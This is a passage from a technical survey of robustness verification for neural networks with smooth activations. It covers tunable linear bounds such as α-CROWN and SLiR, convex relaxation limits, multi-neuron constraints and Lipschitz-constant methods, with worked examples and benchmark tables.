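They trained 22 sigmoid networks with non-negative weights and compared their tool, NeWise, with the other three. NeWise certified the largest average radius on all 22. The gain over the better of VeriNet and DeepCert ranged from about 2.5% to 61%. The headline improvement of 251% compares the standard deviations of the certified radii across images on a tanh network, so it does not mean that the radius grew by that factor. The figure of up to 161% for one-hidden-layer networks is also a ratio of standard deviations. Restricting the weights probably reduces accuracy, since the non-negative networks for CIFAR-10 classified only about 40% of test images correctly.

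The same endpoint rule gave mixed results on ordinary networks with weights of both signs. It beat VeriNet and DeepCert on all 11 convolutional networks, by margins ranging from less than 1% to 35%, but did worse on all nine fully connected networks, by 5% to 12%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks may be closer to monotone because their neurons share weights, but they did not test this explanation.

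### Tuning the slopes

If the best line for a neuron depends on the weights that follow it, a fixed rule will always be wrong for some networks. The alternative is to let an optimiser choose. The difficulty is soundness, since an arbitrary line may cross the curve. One solution is to fix a slope m and shift the line upwards until it just clears the curve:

b(m) = max { σ(z) − mz : l ≤ z ≤ u }.

The line mz + b(m) is then a valid upper line for every slope m, and taking the minimum instead of the maximum gives a valid lower line. An optimiser can therefore try any slopes and stop at any time, and the latest bound will still be sound.

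Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced this kind of tuning with α-CROWN, in *Fast and Complete*. For a ReLU neuron whose interval contains zero, the line αz lies below the activation for every α between 0 and 1, so α-CROWN can tune α. For S-shaped activations, it can tune the point of tangency. It runs back-substitution, differentiates the resulting bound with respect to all the parameters, moves each parameter in the direction that improves the bound, and repeats.

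The example network h(x) = 2 tanh(1 + x) − tanh(1 + 2x) shows what there is to gain. At ε = 0.5, the midpoint tangent for the first neuron and the chord for the second left the upper bound with a slope of −0.124 in x, which costs 0.062 at x = −0.5. The second neuron has no better lower line than its chord, but the first can use any tangent. A steeper tangent, with slope 0.482, cancels the chord's slope exactly. It touches the curve at z = 0.907 instead of z = 1, which raises the line slightly at the centre, but the trade is worth it:

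| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound, midpoint tangent | 0.7752 | 1.1032 |
| Upper bound, tuned tangent | 0.7744 | 1.0470 |
| True maximum | 0.7686 | 0.9242 |
| Gap, midpoint tangent | 0.0066 | 0.1790 |
| Gap, tuned tangent | 0.0058 | 0.1228 |

On this network, tuning removes almost a third of the gap at ε = 0.5 but only about an eighth at ε = 0.1. As the region shrinks, the midpoint slopes come closer to cancelling without tuning. The tuned and untuned gaps both approach 0.64ε², so tuning leaves the convergence order at two.

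For one hidden layer, the search cannot converge to a poor local minimum, because the bound is convex in the slopes. For each fixed z, σ(z) − mz is linear in m, and a maximum of linear functions is convex, so b(m) is convex. The final upper bound adds such terms with positive coefficients, and maximising over x preserves convexity. In deeper networks, back-substitution multiplies slopes from different layers and the intervals change with the lines, so gradient descent may converge to slopes that are good but not optimal.

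For the sigmoid, the shift has a closed formula. The maximum lies either at an endpoint or where the curve has slope m, and the sigmoid has slope m where its value is

½ ± √(¼ − m).

For tanh, the corresponding values are ±√(1 − m). As m changes, the line rotates around the curve. *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification* (Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham, 2024) derives tunable lines of this kind for the sigmoid. As the optimiser adjusts them, the lines together trace out the smallest convex region that contains the curve.

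### Extending the method to GELU, Swish and Mish

GELU, Swish and Mish, which is z · tanh(softplus(z)), have no convenient formula for the points where their slope equals m. People usually have to derive tunable lines for a new activation by hand. Kern and colleagues (2026) built SLiR to avoid that work. It uses the exact shift where a formula exists, and otherwise needs only a Lipschitz constant for the activation, which is a limit on how steep it can be.

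Solving for b(m) with a guaranteed numerical method at each step of gradient descent, for every neuron, would be too slow. SLiR does the expensive work once, before tuning begins:

1. It approximates the activation by a chain of straight segments, each as long as possible while the error stays near 10⁻⁴.
2. It shifts each segment up until it provably clears the curve, and makes a second chain that stays below the curve in the same way.
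3. During tuning, it computes b(m) from the upper chain instead of the activation. On each segment the difference between the chain and the line mz is linear, so its maximum lies at one of the segment's ends.

The proof in step 2 comes from a classical algorithm by Piyavskii. If a function's slope never exceeds L in absolute value, then between two sampled points the function must stay under a roof formed by a line of slope L rising from the left point and a line of slope −L falling to the right one. The algorithm samples the function below the highest roof peak, which replaces that roof with two lower ones, and repeats until the highest peak is within 10⁻⁴ of the curve. SLiR speeds this up by using a smaller L where the activation is flatter.

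Many slopes give valid lines that are looser than another valid line everywhere inside the interval, so soundness alone does not make tuning work well. For an upper line, the useful slopes are those that occur on the upper edge of the curve's convex hull, the smallest convex region containing the curve. For tanh on [0.5, 1.5], these slopes range from 0.181 to 0.786. SLiR estimates this range for each neuron and uses a sigmoid function to keep the slope inside it. When Kern and colleagues used a wider range of slopes, the number of images proved robust on one network fell from 86 to 79.

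They compared SLiR with α-CROWN on the two GELU networks already described and on similar networks with other activations, using 100 images for each and the same allowed changes per pixel. Arrows in the table show the number of images proved robust before and after 20 steps of tuning.

| Network | No counterexample found | α-CROWN | SLiR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, GELU | 92 | 64 → 70 | 72 → 75 |
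| MNIST, Swish | 86 | 34 → 47 | 76 → 76 |
| MNIST, Mish | 92 | 0 → 6 | 63 → 66 |
| MNIST, LiSHT | 95 | 0 → 9 | 81 → 86 |
| CIFAR-10, GELU | 60 | 11 → 14 | 20 → 21 |
| CIFAR-10, Swish | 61 | 2 → 5 | 23 → 23 |
| CIFAR-10, Mish | 60 | 0 → 1 | 19 → 20 |
| CIFAR-10, LiSHT | 56 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Kern and colleagues report that SLiR verifies up to 7.8 times more properties than the state of the art. That ratio matches the results on the MNIST network with the LiSHT activation, z · tanh(z), where SLiR verified 86 images and the best competing tool, an example-guided method by Paulsen and Wang, verified 11. On CIFAR-10 with the same activation, neither SLiR nor α-CROWN verified any images.

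On more common activations, SLiR's advantage depends heavily on which method it is compared with. α-CROWN has hand-made lines for GELU, and SLiR's lead over it after tuning is five images on MNIST and seven on CIFAR-10. For an activation without such lines, α-CROWN breaks the function into elementary operations and relaxes each one. Mish consists of many such operations, so breaking it up effectively makes the network deeper, which loosens the bounds and slows the computation. SOL, which computes one near-optimal pair of lines without tuning, comes much closer to SLiR. On MNIST, it proved 73 images with GELU and 76 with Swish, against SLiR's 75 and 76. On CIFAR-10 with Swish, it proved 24, one more than SLiR.

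Good initial lines account for most of SLiR's success on these networks, and tuning adds little. On MNIST with GELU, SLiR verified more images before tuning than α-CROWN did after it, and took 647 seconds compared with α-CROWN's 3,488. Tuning SLiR raised its total time to 5,794 seconds and verified three more images.

Tuning mattered more on fully connected MNIST networks with six layers of 500 neurons. With tanh, it raised the number of images verified from 10 to 20 for α-CROWN and from 16 to 21 for SLiR. With sigmoid, α-CROWN rose from 27 to 33 and SLiR from 29 to 33. The two approaches give nearly the same results when hand-made lines already exist and the optimiser has enough time.

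### The limit of one neuron at a time

Even after tuning, SLiR left 17 of the 92 possible images undecided on MNIST with GELU, and 39 of 60 on CIFAR-10. Better slopes might settle some of them. But enclosing each neuron separately limits how tight the bounds can get, whatever slopes a tool chooses.

Over a neuron's input interval, any line that bounds the activation curve from above or below also bounds the curve's convex hull. The hull is therefore the tightest convex relaxation of that neuron, and a tool that used the hull for every neuron would do at least as well as one that used two lines. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) call the gap that remains with the hulls a convex relaxation barrier.

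On h with ε = 0.5, the barrier is easy to compute. Both pre-activation intervals lie where tanh is concave, so the upper edge of each hull is the curve itself and the lower edge is the chord. The best upper bound is the maximum of

2 tanh(1 + x) − (0.482 + 0.964x),

which is 1.0470, attained at x = −0.093. This is exactly what the tuned lines gave, so no further tuning can help. At that x, the second neuron really outputs 0.672, but its hull also allows 0.392. The relaxation picks the lower value because it makes h larger, and it has no record that the first neuron's output rules it out.

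Salman and colleagues measured how much the barrier matters in practice on ReLU networks. The hull of a ReLU neuron is a triangle, so the best relaxation is a linear program that can be solved exactly. They first solved two such programs for every hidden neuron to get the tightest possible intervals, and then solved one for each wrong label. The experiments used more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 nodes.

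They compared the results by robust error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies or could misclassify after an allowed change. An attack gives a lower bound on this error, and a relaxation gives an upper bound. An exact mixed-integer solver narrowed the range further, but it sometimes reached its one-hour limit. The figures below are for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

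| Training and radius | Attack | Exact solver | Best relaxation | Fast relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 20.4% | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| For the relaxation, 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |
| For the relaxation, 0.3 | 57.3% | 59.9% | 60.2% | 66.9% |

The fast relaxation uses one heuristic choice of lines per neuron. In the first row, solving the relaxation exactly lowered the upper limit by about ten percentage points. Between 63% and 82% of the gap remained, depending on where the true error lies in the solver's range. The networks in the last two rows were trained to make the relaxation tight. At radius 0.3 the exact solution closed nearly the whole gap, but that network has a robust error of about 60%, so the bound has little practical use.

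Certified radii gave similar results. On MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the smallest harmful change an attack found was 1.5 to 5 times the largest radius any relaxation certified. On CIFAR-10 the factor was between 1.5 and 2. These comparisons used only ten images per dataset, and some of the difference may come from the attack rather than the relaxation.

The argument that the hull limits every neuron-by-neuron method doesn't depend on ReLU, so it applies equally to tanh and GELU, and therefore to α-CROWN and SLiR. Some other methods use the Lagrangian dual of the problem, which keeps the original curves and penalizes violations of each neuron's equation. Salman and colleagues prove that, for a list of activations including sigmoid and tanh, the best bound these methods can reach is exactly the one the hulls give.

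The measurements do not carry over to smooth networks in the same way. A ReLU neuron whose interval excludes zero has no relaxation error, while a smooth neuron nearly always has some. But a smooth neuron's error shrinks with the square of the interval's width, while the error of the ReLU triangle around zero shrinks only in proportion to the width. Salman and colleagues ran no experiments on smooth networks, so the size of the barrier there is untested. Measuring it would also take more computation, because the hull of tanh has curved edges and the relaxation is no longer a linear program. The barrier's size can't be inferred from the images SLiR leaves undecided, because its gradient descent may not reach the best slopes.

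### Bounding several neurons together

The barrier disappears if a tool is allowed to relate neurons to each other. Let a₁ and a₂ be the outputs of the two neurons in h. The single inequality

2a₁ − a₂ ≤ 0.9242

holds for every |x| ≤ 0.5 and gives the exact maximum. It is a multi-neuron constraint. On such a small network, finding the number on the right is the whole problem, so nothing is gained. In a large network, a tool can find useful constraints on small groups of neurons and add them to the individual lines.

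A related idea keeps one neuron at a time but considers its inputs separately instead of only their weighted sum. Take a = max(0, x₁ + x₂) with both inputs in [−1, 1]. The usual upper line on [−2, 2] is a ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1, which allows a to be 1 at x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1, although the true value is 0. The two constraints

a ≤ x₁ + 1 and a ≤ x₂ + 1

are also valid, and the second forces a = 0 at that point. Their average is the usual line, so together they are strictly stronger. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) developed this relaxation for ReLU networks in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*. A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many constraints of this kind, and their method adds only those that the current solution violates.

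The same geometry applies to some smooth activations. If softplus replaces ReLU in the example, the chord gives an upper bound of 1.127 at x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1, where the true value is ln 2 ≈ 0.693. A relaxation over both inputs is exact there because the point is a corner of the input box. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues did not test the idea on smooth networks, however.

*Convex Hull Approximation for Activation Functions* (Ma, Wang and Bai, 2025) approximates the joint convex hull of several neurons with general activations, and its tests include sigmoid and tanh. Kern and colleagues point out that the method does not tune slopes, so a user must choose between joint constraints and optimised lines.

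Cost is the main obstacle to all these methods. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, try to limit it by adding joint constraints for only two or three neurons in one layer. Their tool scores each neuron by how much its relaxation appears to loosen the output, adapting a rule that others designed for choosing which neuron to split. It then forms constraints such as

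(a₁ − α₁z₁) − (a₂ − α₂z₂) ≤ t,

where α₁ and α₂ are slopes from the neurons' existing lines. Each term can enter with a plus sign, a minus sign or not at all, as long as at least two appear. That gives four sign patterns for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four, which explains why the groups are so small. To find t, the tool divides each chosen neuron's interval into parts, bounds the left-hand side for every combination of parts, and keeps the largest result.

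They added the method to the verifier Marabou, which otherwise uses DeepPoly, and ran the method only once, at the start of each problem. One of the test networks combines leaky ReLU, a piecewise linear activation, with sigmoid. Another combines ReLU with multiplication and softmax, the function that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities. They tested each network on 36 problems, with a time limit of just under four hours per problem.

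| Problems solved, out of 36 | DeepPoly only | A few neurons jointly | Nearly all neurons jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 18 | 27 | 18 |
| ReLU, multiplication and softmax | 10 | 29 | 36 |

On the sigmoid network, constraining a few neurons solved one and a half times as many problems as DeepPoly, and both averaged about 20 seconds per solved problem. Constraining nearly all the neurons did not improve on DeepPoly. On the softmax network, constraining nearly all the neurons solved every problem but took 6,485 seconds on average, compared with 54 seconds when only a few were constrained.

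This is weak evidence about smooth networks. All 36 problems for each network use a single MNIST image at different radii, and neither network uses smooth activations throughout. The baseline was DeepPoly with its fixed lines, so the results also do not show how much the joint constraints would help if α-CROWN or SLiR had already tuned the slopes.

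## Lipschitz constants and slope limits

Linear relaxation has to follow every neuron through the network. A Lipschitz bound needs only one number for the network as a whole. If L is a Lipschitz constant of f on the input set X, then |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y in X. On a ball with centre x₀ and radius ε, this gives

f(x) ≤ f(x₀) + Lε.

Once a tool has L, the bound costs one evaluation of the network. To see what the bound discards, write the change in f as an integral along the straight line from x₀ to x:

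f(x) − f(x₀) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(x₀ + t(x − x₀)) · (x − x₀) dt.

The bound replaces the gradient at every point of the line with the steepest gradient anywhere in X, taken to point straight along x − x₀. It doesn't use the gradient at the centre, even though computing that takes little compute, or account for where in the region the function is steep. For example, tanh(1 + 2x) on |x| ≤ 0.5 has slope 2 at the left end and 0.14 at the right end, so the smallest valid constant is 2 and the upper bound is 0.76 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.76. The function never exceeds 0.964, because the steep part lies to the left of the centre, where the function is lower.

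The bound loosens further over a box if L is defined using Euclidean distance. The corners of a box of radius ε in n dimensions are √n · ε from the centre, so the bound becomes f(x₀) + L√n · ε. For a function that depends on only one of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the term L√n · ε is 28 times larger than necessary. Defining L using the largest change in any coordinate avoids this looseness.

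The remaining problem is to find L. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, note that computing the smallest valid constant is NP-hard. Sampling gradients takes little compute but is unsound, because it can miss the steepest point. The example network h(x) = 2 tanh(1 + x) − tanh(1 + 2x) has slope zero at x = 0, so an estimate from the centre alone would give L = 0, wrongly implying that h is constant. Tools therefore compute upper bounds on the constant.

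### From layer norms to LipLT

The cheapest estimate multiplies the amplification of each layer. A weight matrix W stretches a difference between two inputs by at most its spectral norm ‖W‖, and an activation with slopes between 0 and 1, such as tanh, stretches it by at most 1. Hence

L ≤ ‖Wₘ‖ · … · ‖W₁‖.

*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) calls the product of the weight matrices' norms the trivial bound. This bound assumes that each layer's output points in the direction that the next matrix stretches most. In the example network, W₁ is the column (1, 2) and W₂ is the row (2, −1), both with norm √5, so the product is 5. Multiplying the weights along each path and adding the absolute values gives a slightly tighter bound, 2 · 1 + 1 · 2 = 4. Neither bound accounts for the opposite signs of the two paths. If both neurons had the same slope, their effects on h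 would cancel, since W₂W₁ = 0.

LipLT recovers part of this cancellation. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*. For an activation with slopes between α and β, they write

σ(z) = ½(α + β)z + ψ(z).

The first part is linear, and the remainder ψ has slopes between −½(β − α) and ½(β − α). For one hidden layer, bounding the two parts separately gives

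L ≤ ½(α + β)‖W₂W₁‖ + ½(β − α)‖W₂‖‖W₁‖.

The linear part takes the norm of the product W₂W₁, so terms of opposite sign can cancel. With α = 0 and β = 1, the estimate is the average of ‖W₂W₁‖ and ‖W₂‖‖W₁‖, which for h is (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5.

The pattern continues in deeper networks. With three weight matrices, the estimate is the average of four numbers:

‖W₃W₂W₁‖, ‖W₃W₂‖‖W₁‖, ‖W₃‖‖W₂W₁‖ and ‖W₃‖‖W₂‖‖W₁‖.

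LipLT averages the bounds from different groupings of the layers. None of these bounds can exceed the plain product, so their average can't either. The number of groupings doubles with each layer, but a recursion computes the average from a number of matrix norms that grows only with the square of the depth.

Fazlyab and colleagues compared the plain product with LipLT on MNIST classifiers. The Lipschitz constant of the difference between two class scores, averaged over all pairs of classes, was 266 with the plain product and 64 with LipLT. Applying LipLT directly to the difference also gave a smaller constant than adding the separate LipLT constants of the two scores, which gave 213 on average, or multiplying the constant of the whole network by √2, which gave 420. The networks used ReLU, but tanh networks with the same weights would get the same constants, because global LipLT uses only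 the weights and the slope limits, which are 0 and 1 for both activations. The comparison probably favours LipLT, however, because the training penalised the LipLT constant.

### Why a refinement can do worse than the plain product

A small input region confines each neuron to a part of its activation curve, and the slopes there may vary much less than over the whole curve. Sharifi and Fazlyab use these local limits, αᵢ and βᵢ for neuron i, in a version they call local LipLT. It moves a slope dᵢ from each activation into the linear part. With D the diagonal matrix of the dᵢ and R the diagonal matrix of the largest slopes left in the remainders, the estimate for one hidden layer is

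L(d) = ‖W₂DW₁‖ + ‖W₂‖‖RW₁‖.

Setting d to zero recovers the plain product with local slopes. The natural choice is the midpoint, dᵢ = ½(αᵢ + βᵢ), as in the global version, because it leaves the smallest remainder. Their two-neuron example shows that the midpoint can loosen the bound. In this example, W₁ has rows (1, 2) and (1, 2), and W₂ has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). One neuron has slopes between 0.2 and 0.8 and the other between 0.6 and 0.7.

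| Slopes moved into the linear part | d | Linear part | Remainder | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain product) | (0, 0) | 0 | 6.22 | 6.22 |
| Midpoints | (0.5, 0.65) | 4.78 | 1.78 | 6.56 |
| Half the upper limits | (0.4, 0.35) | 2.98 | 3.11 | 6.09 |
| Best choice found numerically | about (0.5, 0.23) | 2.70 | 3.26 | 5.96 |

The plain product depends on the length of the vector of upper limits (0.8, 0.7), which is 1.063. Moving the midpoints splits this vector into (0.5, 0.65) and (0.3, 0.05), with lengths 0.820 and 0.304, which add up to 1.124. Splitting a vector into parts that point in different directions always increases the total length. Here the increase outweighs the gain from the linear part, because all the weights are positive and nothing can cancel. Setting the midpoints to half the upper limits splits the vector into two equal, parallel parts, so the total length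 stays at 1.063. Sharifi and Fazlyab prove that this choice never does worse than the plain product, at any depth. The global version is also safe, because every neuron has the same limits, which makes the two parts parallel.

On this network, no slopes within the limits can produce a constant above 5.95, so the best choice is almost exact.

The ranking reverses on h. For ε = 0.1, using half the upper limits gives a constant of 1.44, while using the midpoints gives 0.60. The linear parts of the two neurons nearly cancel, so moving as much of each slope as possible into them lowers the estimate. The difference grows as the region shrinks. Both slope limits of a neuron then approach its slope at the centre, so the midpoint remainder vanishes and the midpoint estimate approaches the true gradient norm, which is 0 for h. Using half the upper limits always leaves half of each slope in the remainder,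 and the resulting estimate for h approaches 1.05. A tool could compute both estimates and keep the smaller one.

### Slope limits as a semidefinite program

LipLT still bounds the linear part and the remainder separately. LipSDP, published in 2019, puts the slope limits of all neurons into one optimisation problem. Take two inputs that differ by Δx, and let Δzᵢ and Δaᵢ be the resulting differences in a neuron's pre-activation and output. The ratio Δaᵢ/Δzᵢ lies between α and β, so

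(Δaᵢ − αΔzᵢ)(βΔzᵢ − Δaᵢ) ≥ 0.

This is a quadratic constraint. LipSDP looks for non-negative multipliers tᵢ and the smallest ρ for which

ρ‖Δx‖² − ‖Δf‖² ≥ 2 Σ tᵢ(Δaᵢ − αΔzᵢ)(βΔzᵢ − Δaᵢ)

holds for all values of Δx and Δa. The right-hand side is never negative for a real pair of inputs, so √ρ is a Lipschitz constant. Both sides are quadratic, so the condition says that a certain matrix has no eigenvalue of the wrong sign, and a semidefinite programming solver can minimise ρ subject to it.

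For h, the solution is small enough to check by hand. With α = 0, β = 1, multipliers 4 and 1, and ρ = 4, expanding both sides confirms that

4Δx² − (2Δa₁ − Δa₂)² = 8Δa₁(Δx − Δa₁) + 2Δa₂(2Δx − Δa₂) + (2Δx − 2Δa₁ − Δa₂)².

The first two terms on the right are the slope constraints of the two neurons, and the last is a square, so the left-hand side is never negative. Since Δh = 2Δa₁ − Δa₂, this gives |Δh| ≤ 2|Δx|. No method that uses only the fact that the slopes lie between 0 and 1 can prove a smaller bound, because slopes of 1 and 0 would give h a derivative of 2. But both slopes depend on x, so they cannot vary independently, and the steepest slope of h is about 1.53.

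The original LipSDP had a variant whose multipliers coupled different neurons. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses one multiplier per neuron because other researchers had found counterexamples to the coupled version. Fazlyab and colleagues point out that the theorem also holds for negative α, so it covers GELU and SiLU. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, classifies the method as a convex relaxation.

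The main drawback of LipSDP is computation time, since its matrix contains a block for every layer. On a drone controller with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, Sharifi and Fazlyab took 7.4 seconds to compute constants with LipSDP, 0.16 with local LipLT and 0.06 with the plain product.

Several newer estimators make the program scale to deep networks. Xu and Sivaranjani split the large matrix condition into a chain of small ones, each involving the weights of two consecutive layers. Each step passes one matrix to the next, so the running time grows linearly with depth. The split is exact, but the method may still give a larger constant than LipSDP because it fixes each layer's multipliers before processing the layers further on. A faster variant replaces each small semidefinite program with a closed formula. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026)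 adds that the memory needed by ECLipsE, the predecessor of this method, does not grow with depth.

### Local constants

A local Lipschitz constant has to hold only on X, so it can be far smaller than a global one, which must account for the steepest point in the whole input space. The gradient of a one-hidden-layer network is W₂SW₁, where S is the diagonal matrix of the neurons' slopes. Given the pre-activation intervals, a tool can bound each slope and then use interval arithmetic to bound each entry of this product. For h with ε = 0.1, the slopes of the two neurons lie in [0.359, 0.487] and [0.305, 0.559], so the derivative 2s₁ − 2s₂ lies in [−0.400, 0.364] and 0.400 is a valid constant. For ε = 0.5, the same calculation gives 1.64.

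RecurJac, which Huan Zhang and others published in 2019, carries such bounds through a deep network. According to Sharifi and Fazlyab, it recursively bounds each entry of the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives, layer by layer.

Intervals for the slopes lose the dependence on x, just as intervals for the outputs do. The remedy is again to enclose each slope between two straight lines instead of two constants. For ε = 0.1, bounding each neuron's slope with a tangent and a chord gives −0.150 ≤ h′ ≤ 0.134. This lowers the Lipschitz bound from 0.400 to 0.150, close to the exact local value of 0.144. In *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022), Zhouxing Shi and others apply bound propagation to local Lipschitz constants in a similar way. Xu and Sivaranjani note that such methods can be combined with branch and bound.

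Xu and Sivaranjani localise their own method differently. Before processing a layer, they use the matrix from the previous step to get a Lipschitz constant for each of the layer's pre-activations. They multiply this constant by the region's radius to find how far the pre-activation can move from its value at the centre. The resulting interval gives slope limits for the neuron, which replace 0 and 1 in the next small program. They prove that, in the full program, narrower limits never make the constant worse. In their experiments, the local estimates approached the norm of the Jacobian at the centre as the region shrank.

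However, their paper gives the wrong upper slope limit for tanh on intervals that contain zero. It defines the limit on [a, b] as 1 − tanh² of the smaller of |a| and |b|, but tanh has slope 1 at zero. For [−1, 2], the formula gives 0.42 instead of 1, so an implementation that followed it literally would be unsound.

### Tools built on a Lipschitz constant

DeepGO (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) applies the idea behind Piyavskii's algorithm to the whole network, while SLiR uses it on single activations. DeepGO extends the search from one input to several by nesting, so for each trial value of the first input it searches over the second, and so on. It treats the network as a black box with a known Lipschitz constant, so it works with any mixture of Lipschitz layers. But each additional input multiplies the number of evaluations, which restricts the method to problems where few inputs vary.

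ReachLipBnB (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2023) searches over boxes instead. It computes a Lipschitz constant with LipSDP for each output direction of interest before the search begins. Then it repeats a simple loop:

1. For each box, the value at the centre plus L times the distance to a corner is an upper bound on the maximum, and the value at the centre is a lower bound.
2. The largest upper bound over all boxes is an upper bound on the maximum over X, and the largest centre value is a lower bound.
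3. If the two differ by less than the chosen tolerance, the tool stops. Otherwise it splits the box with the largest upper bound.

The result is complete up to the tolerance. The tool samples trajectories and takes the output directions from their principal components, so that the enclosure fits the shape of the reachable set. For a control system, it multiplies the last layer of the controller by the matrix that maps control inputs to motion, so that the network directly outputs its contribution to the next state.

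Bounding a box therefore takes almost no computation, but the bounds improve slowly as the boxes shrink. On Sharifi and Fazlyab's drone benchmark, the tool ran out of memory.

### Keeping the slope limits and dropping the constant

A Lipschitz constant summarises how differences grow, but reachability requires bounds on values, which a tool can compute directly from slope limits. Reach-SDP, which Hu, Fazlyab and others published in 2020, does this for networks inside control loops. It describes the input set and each activation by quadratic constraints, then searches for the smallest b such that c·y ≤ b follows from a weighted sum of those constraints. The program has the same structure as LipSDP, but it works with the values themselves, so the biases and the input set affect the result. LipSDP compares two arbitrary inputs, which removes the biases and any information about where on the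 curve a neuron operates.

How tight the result is depends on which quadratic constraints describe the activation. A standard pair for tanh is

a(z − a) ≥ 0 and 1 − a² ≥ 0.

Tanh's slope limits of 0 and 1 keep its output a between 0 and its input z, and its range keeps a between −1 and 1. At z = 1, these two constraints together allow any output from 0 to 1, while tanh(1) is about 0.76. Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026) construct tighter constraints in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*. Each one is a quadratic inequality in z and a that holds along the curve for all z between −20 and 20.

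They find candidates by sampling points on and off the curve and fitting a quadratic that is positive at the points on the curve and negative at the others. The fit doesn't guarantee the sign between samples, so they check each candidate separately. They divide the domain into ten intervals, approximate tanh on each by a polynomial with a known error, and use a solver to write the candidate in a form that cannot be negative anywhere within that error. Eight constraints passed, and together with 1 − a² ≥ 0 they replace the standard pair.

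Khalife and colleagues tested tanh networks with random weights, two outputs and every input between −1 and 1. They averaged the results over 100 networks for each of 27 network sizes. The table covers the networks with six hidden layers. Its three middle columns show how much wider or narrower the output intervals were than those obtained with the new constraints. CORA, the fastest tool in the comparison, propagates zonotopes, which are sets obtained by mapping a box linearly.

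| Inputs, neurons per layer | Standard pair | α-CROWN | CORA | Time, new constraints | Time, α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 16 | +94.7% | −24.5% | +10.7% | 3.7 s | 23.2 s |
| 40, 16 | +93.3% | −13.8% | +10.0% | 6.3 s | 22.4 s |
| 10, 64 | +87.7% | +10.1% | +22.4% | 301 s | 22.6 s |
| 40, 64 | +84.4% | +24.8% | +29.1% | 378 s | 21.7 s |

Replacing the better constraints with the standard pair made the intervals from the same semidefinite program between 39% and 95% wider over all 27 network sizes. Compared with the program using the better constraints, α-CROWN, which tunes its straight lines, gave narrower intervals on average with 16 neurons per layer and wider ones at every size with 64. The semidefinite program took 378 seconds on the largest networks, while CORA took 0.12 seconds. The times are not strictly comparable across all the tools, because α-CROWN ran on a GPU and the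 others ran on a desktop processor.

These results do not show how much the new constraints improve on slope limits, because the standard pair does not include slope limits. The new constraints also have to hold on the whole of [−20, 20], although many neurons stay within a much smaller interval. Constraints fitted to each neuron's own interval could be tighter, but Khalife and colleagues did not test them in this comparison. Trained networks may also behave differently from random ones.

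### The estimate and the form of the bound

A Lipschitz bound can be loose because L is larger than necessary, or because no bound of the form f(x₀) + Lε can follow the function closely. The example network separates the two effects, since its exact constants are easy to compute. With h(0) ≈ 0.7616, the estimates give these upper bounds:

| How the constant is found | L, ε = 0.1 | Bound, ε = 0.1 | L, ε = 0.5 | Bound, ε = 0.5 |
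|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 5 | 1.262 | 5 | 3.262 |
| Product along each path, added up | 4 | 1.162 | 4 | 2.762 |
| Global LipLT | 2.5 | 1.012 | 2.5 | 2.012 |
| Global LipSDP | 2 | 0.962 | 2 | 1.762 |
| Exact global constant | 1.53 | 0.915 | 1.53 | 1.526 |
| Local intervals for the slopes | 0.400 | 0.802 | 1.64 | 1.581 |
| Exact local constant | 0.144 | 0.776 | 0.499 | 1.011 |
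| True maximum | | 0.769 | | 0.924 |

With the constant 4, the gap at ε = 0.5 is 1.84. Using the exact local constant reduces the gap by 1.75, so about 95% of it comes from the estimate of the constant and 5% from the form of the bound. At ε = 0.1, the estimate accounts for 98%. Most of that loss comes from using a global constant, since even the exact global constant leaves a gap of 0.146, compared with 0.033 for the crude local intervals and 0.0075 for the exact local constant.

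With the exact local constant, this bound is competitive with linear relaxation. At ε = 0.5, it gives 1.011, whereas no method that encloses each neuron separately can give a bound below 1.047. The constant describes h as a whole, so it includes the cancellation between the two neurons. In a large network, however, finding that constant means maximising the gradient norm over X, which is as hard as the original problem.

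The estimate also determines the convergence order. With a fixed global constant, the gap for small ε is about (L − ‖∇f(x₀)‖)ε, which is order one unless L equals the gradient norm at the centre. An exact local constant shrinks with the region and gives order two. If the curvature constant is κ, the gradient norm on the ball is at most ‖∇f(x₀)‖ + κε, while f reaches at least f(x₀) + ‖∇f(x₀)‖ε − ½κε², so the gap is at most 1.5κε². Local intervals for the slopes also give order two on h, with a gap of about 3.2ε² compared with 0.64ε² for the exact constant.

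The 5% figure depends on the example, because h has its minimum at the centre and rises on both sides. For the single neuron tanh(1 + 2x) with |x| ≤ 0.5, the Lipschitz constant 2 is exact, but the bound still exceeds the maximum by 0.80. A better estimate of L cannot reduce this gap, because all of it comes from the form of the bound.

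## Polynomial enclosures built neuron by neuron

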